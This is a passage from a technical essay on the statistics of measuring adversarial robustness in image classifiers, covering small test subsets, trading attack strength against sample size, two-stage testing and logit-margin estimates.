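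Testing at a single ε is the better basis for ranking defences on a leaderboard with a stated limit, provided that the curve is published too. The curve is more informative when a defence's users can't say how large an attack will be. An evaluator can also use one test to correct the other. If AutoAttack finds an error at 8/255 on an image whose measured L∞ distance is 10/255, that distance is too long, and the evaluator can lower it to 8/255 before drawing the curve.

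## 2022–2026: small subsets return, and how to divide the computing

AutoAttack made it practical to test on full test sets, but only for models where each pass took a few milliseconds. Some newer defences run a large network many times for every image, so each pass takes far longer. Evaluators of these defences have gone back to testing on a few hundred images, even with attacks that need much less computation than Carlini-Wagner.

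### 512 images for diffusion purification

Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, proposed a defence called DiffPure, which adds random noise to an image and then reconstructs the image with a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise step by step. An ordinary classifier then labels the result. On CIFAR-10, this raised the time to classify one image from 0.055 to 10.56 seconds. The attack must compute gradients through every reconstruction step, and because the noise differs each time, one version of the attack averages each gradient over 20 random runs. Nie and colleagues therefore measured robust accuracy on a fixed random subset of 512 test images.

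To check the subset, they attacked 25 existing models on it and compared the results with RobustBench's. The gap was below 1.5 percentage points for 16 of the models, and they concluded that the subset was an effective substitute for the full test set. But sampling error alone would produce gaps of about this size. At a robust accuracy of 60%, 512 images give a standard error of 2.2 points, so a random subset lands within 1.5 points of the full result about half the time. The largest shift, from 56.17% to 59.18%, was 1.4 standard errors. One ImageNet model moved from 29.22% to 31.06%, which is less than one standard error (2.0 points). The 512 images therefore seem to be an ordinary random sample, which still leaves a 95% margin of error of about ±4 points for a new model.

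All 25 models were tested on the same images, so their shifts are related. Ten of the 11 CIFAR-10 models tested under L∞ scored higher on the subset, as did all four ImageNet models. The subset was evidently a little easier to classify under L∞ attacks than the full set.

Nie and colleagues reduced this problem by comparing DiffPure with most of its rivals on the same 512 images. Under L∞ on CIFAR-10, DiffPure reached 70.64% and the best comparable model 65.24%, a lead of 5.4 points. Using that model's full-set figure of 63.44% would have inflated the lead to 7.2 points. By the paired formula, the 5.4-point lead is larger than its 95% margin unless the two models' results differ on more than 39% of the images.

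The largest gain they report on ImageNet is 7.68 points, with a vision transformer. For that comparison, they did not re-test the rival on the subset but took its 35.5% from the paper that introduced it. The four ImageNet models they did re-test scored 0.7 to 2.9 points higher on the subset, so the true lead is probably smaller.

A small lead on 512 images is weak evidence that one model is more robust than another. Under L2, DiffPure beat the best comparable model by 0.26 points on one architecture, or about one image. Three pairs of models with the same architecture, each less than 0.8 points apart on the full set, swapped places on the subset, although Nie and colleagues write that the relative performance of the methods stayed the same.

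DiffPure's reported result is 70.64% ± 0.39. The test images were a fixed subset, so the ±0.39 can't include the sampling error from choosing them, and that error is about five times as large.

### 200 images for randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing is a defence that classifies many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common answer. If that answer is common enough, an evaluator can use a formula to prove that no change to the image below a certain size can alter it. This doesn't require an attack, but it still takes a lot of computation for each image.

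Lyu, Shaikh and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Randomized Smoothing*, proposed a version of randomized smoothing that first masks the irrelevant parts of the image. They used 50,000 noisy copies per image to estimate the vote share. Certifying one CIFAR-10 image took about 26 seconds on an A100 graphics card, compared with 12 seconds for the standard method. At 26 seconds per image, the full test set would take three days for one model, and they had 72 models of their own method to test (24 combinations of image size and noise level, with three training runs each). They used 200 test images "for computational reasons".

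They later repeated some tests on larger sets. The table gives the smoothed classifiers' accuracy without any attack, averaged over three training runs. The last column gives the gap between the accuracies on 200 and 10,000 images, divided by the standard error for 200.

| Noise level and method | 200 images | 500 images | 10,000 images | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12, standard (retuned) | 79.0% | 82.1% | 82.7% | 1.4 |
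| 0.12, adaptive | 78.5% | 82.3% | 83.4% | 1.9 |
| 0.25, standard (retuned) | 70.6% | 75.6% | 77.2% | 2.2 |
| 0.25, adaptive | 72.6% | 75.9% | 77.7% | 1.7 |

The 200 images were harder than average, which made every model in the table look 4 to 7 points worse. A random sample produces a gap as large as 2.2 standard errors less than 3% of the time. All four rows use the same 200 images, so they are not independent evidence.

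At a noise level of 0.25, Lyu and colleagues report 72.6% for the adaptive method, with a standard deviation of 0.9 points across training runs. The result on the full test set is 5.1 points higher. Repeated runs can't measure this error because retraining changes the model but not the test images.

Comparisons between methods were more reliable, though still imperfect. At a noise level of 0.12, the adaptive method was half a point behind on 200 images and 0.7 points ahead on 10,000. Lyu and colleagues' main claim rests on a much larger difference. When they placed the CIFAR-10 pictures on large distracting backgrounds, the adaptive method led the best alternative by up to 15 points, or 30 images out of 200. Even if the two methods gave different results on half the images, that lead would be three standard errors.

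Readers can't always tell how many images a result is based on. Lyu and colleagues found that the public code for the standard 2019 method uses 500 test images, although the accompanying paper describes certification on the full test set.

### 5,000 images and a defence that hides its gradients

*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, June 2026) replaced the last layer of several robust models with one that compares each image's features with a typical example of every class. To limit computation on ImageNet, Wang used five validation images from each of the 1,000 classes. The new layer raised robust accuracy on four models by 1.5 to 2.7 points.

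With 5,000 images, the standard error is at most 0.7 points. Wang tested the old and new models on the same subset, so the paired margin applies. The smallest gain, 1.5 points, exceeds that margin if the two models give different results on fewer than 29% of the images. This is likely, because the models share all their earlier layers.

The formula may still understate the error. The new layer builds part of its class examples from the other images in the batch, so each image's result depends on the others. If images in a batch tend to succeed or fail together, 5,000 images carry less information than 5,000 independent ones.

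Attack bias is a greater concern. The new layer makes abrupt decisions and gives misleading gradients, as Wang acknowledges. Wang therefore attacks two smoother substitutes for the model, adds the gradient-free Square attack, and takes the lowest accuracy under any single attack as the result. Counting an image as robust only if it survives every attack would be stricter. If the attacks missed errors on 75 of the 5,000 images, that alone could produce a gain of 1.5 points, and testing more images would not reveal the missed errors.

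### More images or longer searches

An evaluator with a fixed amount of computation has to choose between attacking more images and searching longer on each. Let g be the number of gradients per image, n the number of images and G the total number of gradients available. The average squared error of the measured robust accuracy is then

*(attack bias)² + p(1 − p)/n, with n × g = G.*

The second term is the squared standard error. Suppose G is 9 million and robust accuracy is near 50%.

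| Gradients per image | Images | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 90,000 | 100 | 5.0 points |
| 10,000 | 900 | 1.7 |
| 1,000 | 9,000 | 0.5 |

If the 90,000-gradient search had no bias, its typical error would be 5 points. The 1,000-gradient attack is more accurate as long as its bias is below √(5.0² − 0.5²), which is almost 5 points. Any bias in the longer search raises that threshold.

Rony and colleagues' MNIST results show how the choice depends on G. On their ordinary network, the full Carlini-Wagner search overestimated robust accuracy by 1.3 points relative to three attacks combined, and DDN with 1,000 gradients overestimated it by 4.4 points. The next table adds the standard error each attack would have for two values of G.

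| | 9 million gradients | 90 million gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner, images | 100 | 1,000 |
| Carlini-Wagner, typical error | 5.1 points | 2.0 points |
| DDN, images | 9,000 | 10,000 (the whole test set) |
| DDN, typical error | 4.4 points | 4.4 points |

DDN is the better choice for the smaller budget, although its bias is more than three times as large. The two perform equally well at about 12 million gradients, which is enough to run Carlini-Wagner on 135 images. Beyond that, DDN barely improves because almost all of its error is bias. On Mądry and colleagues' MNIST model, the full search had the larger bias (5.7 points against 2.6), so DDN was the better choice at any budget.

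The best division is often between the extremes. Suppose an invented attack has a bias that halves whenever the number of gradients per image quadruples, from 3 points at 100 gradients to 0.3 at 10,000. With a budget of 9 million gradients, the error is lowest when each of 5,000 images gets 1,800. The bias and the standard error are then both 0.7 points, for a typical error of 1.0. Using 900 gradients on each of 10,000 images is almost as good, at 1.1 points, while using 9,000 on each of 1,000 images gives 1.6. For an attack of this kind, the best way to use four times the budget is to double both the number of images and the length of each search.

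### When more images are the wrong choice

Bias doesn't always fall so smoothly, because some defences resist short searches almost completely but fail under longer ones. The random network that Galloway and colleagues tested kept 71% accuracy after 100 iterations and 38% after 1,000, a gap of 33 points. Attacking even 20 images for 1,000 iterations, with a standard error of 11 points, would have given a better estimate than attacking the whole test set for 100.

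The type of attack can matter as much as its length. Nie and colleagues also tested DiffPure with an attack that approximates the gradient of the purification step instead of computing it. With the same purification settings, robust accuracy was 81.4% under this attack and 70.6% under AutoAttack. The difference of almost 11 points is more than five times the standard error for 512 images, so a better attack on fewer images was clearly more useful here than a weaker one on the full test set.

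The formula also treats bias and sampling error as equally harmful, although a confidence interval covers only sampling error. If an attack has a bias of 3 points, testing it on 9,000 images gives an interval of about ±1 point that will almost never contain the true value.

The main difficulty is that the evaluator doesn't know the bias in advance. Estimating it requires a stronger attack on at least some of the images.

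### Two-stage testing

A two-stage test runs a fast attack on every image and a stronger, slower attack on a random sample of the images that survive. Survey statisticians use the same idea, called two-phase or double sampling, when a better measurement costs more than a rough one. The method suits robustness testing particularly well because an adversarial image is proof of an error, so images that the fast attack has broken don't need the strong attack at that ε.

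The numbers in the following example are invented. A cheap attack on 10,000 test images leaves 6,000 standing, or 60%. The evaluator draws 500 of these survivors at random, and the strong attack breaks 25 of them, or 5%. The same share of all survivors would be 300 images, so the estimate is 5,700 of 10,000, or 57%. In general, if a share a survives the cheap attack and the strong attack breaks a share b of the m survivors it tries,

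*robust accuracy ≈ a(1 − b), with standard error a·√(b(1 − b)/m).*

Here the standard error is 0.6 × √(0.05 × 0.95/500), or about 0.6 points. Running the strong attack on 500 images from the whole test set would give a standard error of 2.2 points, and it would take about 7,000 images to match the two-stage precision. For new images of the same kind, the two-stage standard error rises to about 0.75 points, because the 10,000 test images are themselves a sample.

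If the cheap attack uses 1,000 gradients per image and the strong one 90,000, the three options compare as follows.

| Test | Gradients | Standard error on the test set |
|---|---|---|
| Strong attack on 500 random images | 45 million | 2.2 points |
| Cheap attack on 10,000, strong attack on 500 survivors | 55 million | 0.6 |
| Cheap attack on 10,000, strong attack on all 6,000 survivors | 550 million | 0 |

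AutoAttack combines its four attacks in the same way as the last row.

The two-stage test works best when the fast attack finds most of the errors. If the fast attack fails on 9,500 of 10,000 images and the strong attack then breaks 200 of 500 sampled survivors, the estimate is again 57%, but the standard error is 2.1 points, hardly better than without the first stage. The evaluator does learn that the fast attack was inadequate. If the strong attack instead breaks none of the 500, it would break at most about 0.6% of all survivors, with 95% confidence. With 60% of images surviving the first stage, the fast attack then overestimates robustness by at most 0.4 points relative to the strong one.

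The survivors have to be a random sample, and both attacks must use the same norm and ε. If the strong attack is Carlini-Wagner, an error counts only if its distance is within ε. The result applies only to that ε, because an image that the faster attack broke at ε may survive at a smaller limit. The estimate counts images as robust when both attacks fail to break them, so 57% is an overestimate if a better attack would break some of those images.

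### Predicting robustness from logits

In *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024) estimate robust accuracy on the full test set by attacking a few hundred images and computing only the logits for the rest. They use the logit margin, the highest logit minus the second-highest. They call a model margin-consistent if ranking its images by logit margin gives the same order as ranking them by minimal distance.

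For every ε, a margin-consistent model has a logit-margin threshold λ that separates the images that are robust at ε from those that are not. Ngnawé and colleagues prove the converse, that a model with such a threshold for every ε is margin-consistent. If one image has a larger minimal distance than another but a smaller logit margin, then at any ε between the two distances only the first image is robust, and no threshold can put both on the correct side.

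Their method has four steps:

1. Draw a few hundred test images at random.
2. Run a minimum-perturbation attack on them and record which have an error within ε.
3. Choose the λ that best reproduces the robust accuracy on these images.
4. Run the model once on every test image and count those that it classifies correctly with a logit margin above λ.

They compared the two rankings with Kendall's τ, the share of image pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It is 1 for a perfect match, around 0 for unrelated rankings, and 0.8 when 90% of pairs are in the same order. The distances came from FAB, run on all 10,000 test images. Of the 32 robust CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 models they tested under L∞, 30 had a τ between 0.68 and 0.85. Smaller tests on ImageNet and with L2 gave similar values.

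For these models, Ngnawé and colleagues call the estimates from 500 attacked images quite accurate. With 300 images on CIFAR-10, the average absolute error was already below 2 points in most cases. Simply counting how many of 300 random images survive the attack would not do much worse, with an average absolute error of 2.3 points when robust accuracy is 50%. However, Ngnawé and colleagues compared their estimates with AutoAttack's results, so their errors also include differences between FAB and AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10, those differences averaged 1.3 points even when FAB ran on every image.

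Logits should help when λ puts few images on the wrong side. If that share is d, with equal numbers of mistakes in each direction, the standard error is about √(d/n), compared with √(p(1 − p)/n) for simple counting, where p is the robust accuracy and n is the number of images. With 500 images and a robust accuracy of 50%, mistakes on 10% of the images give a standard error of 1.4 points instead of 2.2. At that accuracy, the method is worse than simple counting once λ is wrong for more than a quarter of the images.

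The method failed for two CIFAR-10 models, one by Ding and colleagues (2020) with a τ of 0.28 and one by Xu and colleagues (2023) with a τ of 0.43. For both, a logit threshold high enough to catch 95% of the vulnerable images also flagged about 83% of the robust ones. For the other 30 models, a threshold set the same way flagged between 12% and 33% of the robust images. Both exceptions were trained with methods that directly enlarge the distance to the boundary, so an evaluator can't assume that a new defence of this kind is margin-consistent. τ changes little with sample size, and the evaluator can calculate it from the images already attacked before relying on λ.

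Part of the failure may come from how Ngnawé and colleagues choose λ. They consider only thresholds that catch at least 80% of the vulnerable images in the sample. When the ranking is poor, every such threshold may also reject many robust images, which would make the estimate too low.

For the two exceptions, they trained a small network to predict the distance from the model's internal features. This raised τ to 0.57 and 0.62, but it required distances for 5,000 training images instead of the original method's 500. In any version of the method, if the attack in step 2 misses errors on the sampled images, λ is too low and the estimate of robust accuracy on the full test set is too high.

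Logit margins are safer for choosing which survivors to attack in a two-stage test. Suppose the strong attack would break 14% of the 2,000 survivors with the smallest logit margins and 0.5% of the other 4,000 in the earlier example. If the evaluator attacks 300 from the first group and 200 from the second, and weights each result by the size of its group, the standard error falls from 0.6 points to 0.45. Random selection would need about 850 survivors to match that. Misleading logit margins would make the estimate less precise but wouldn't bias it, because the strong attack still tests a random sample from each group.
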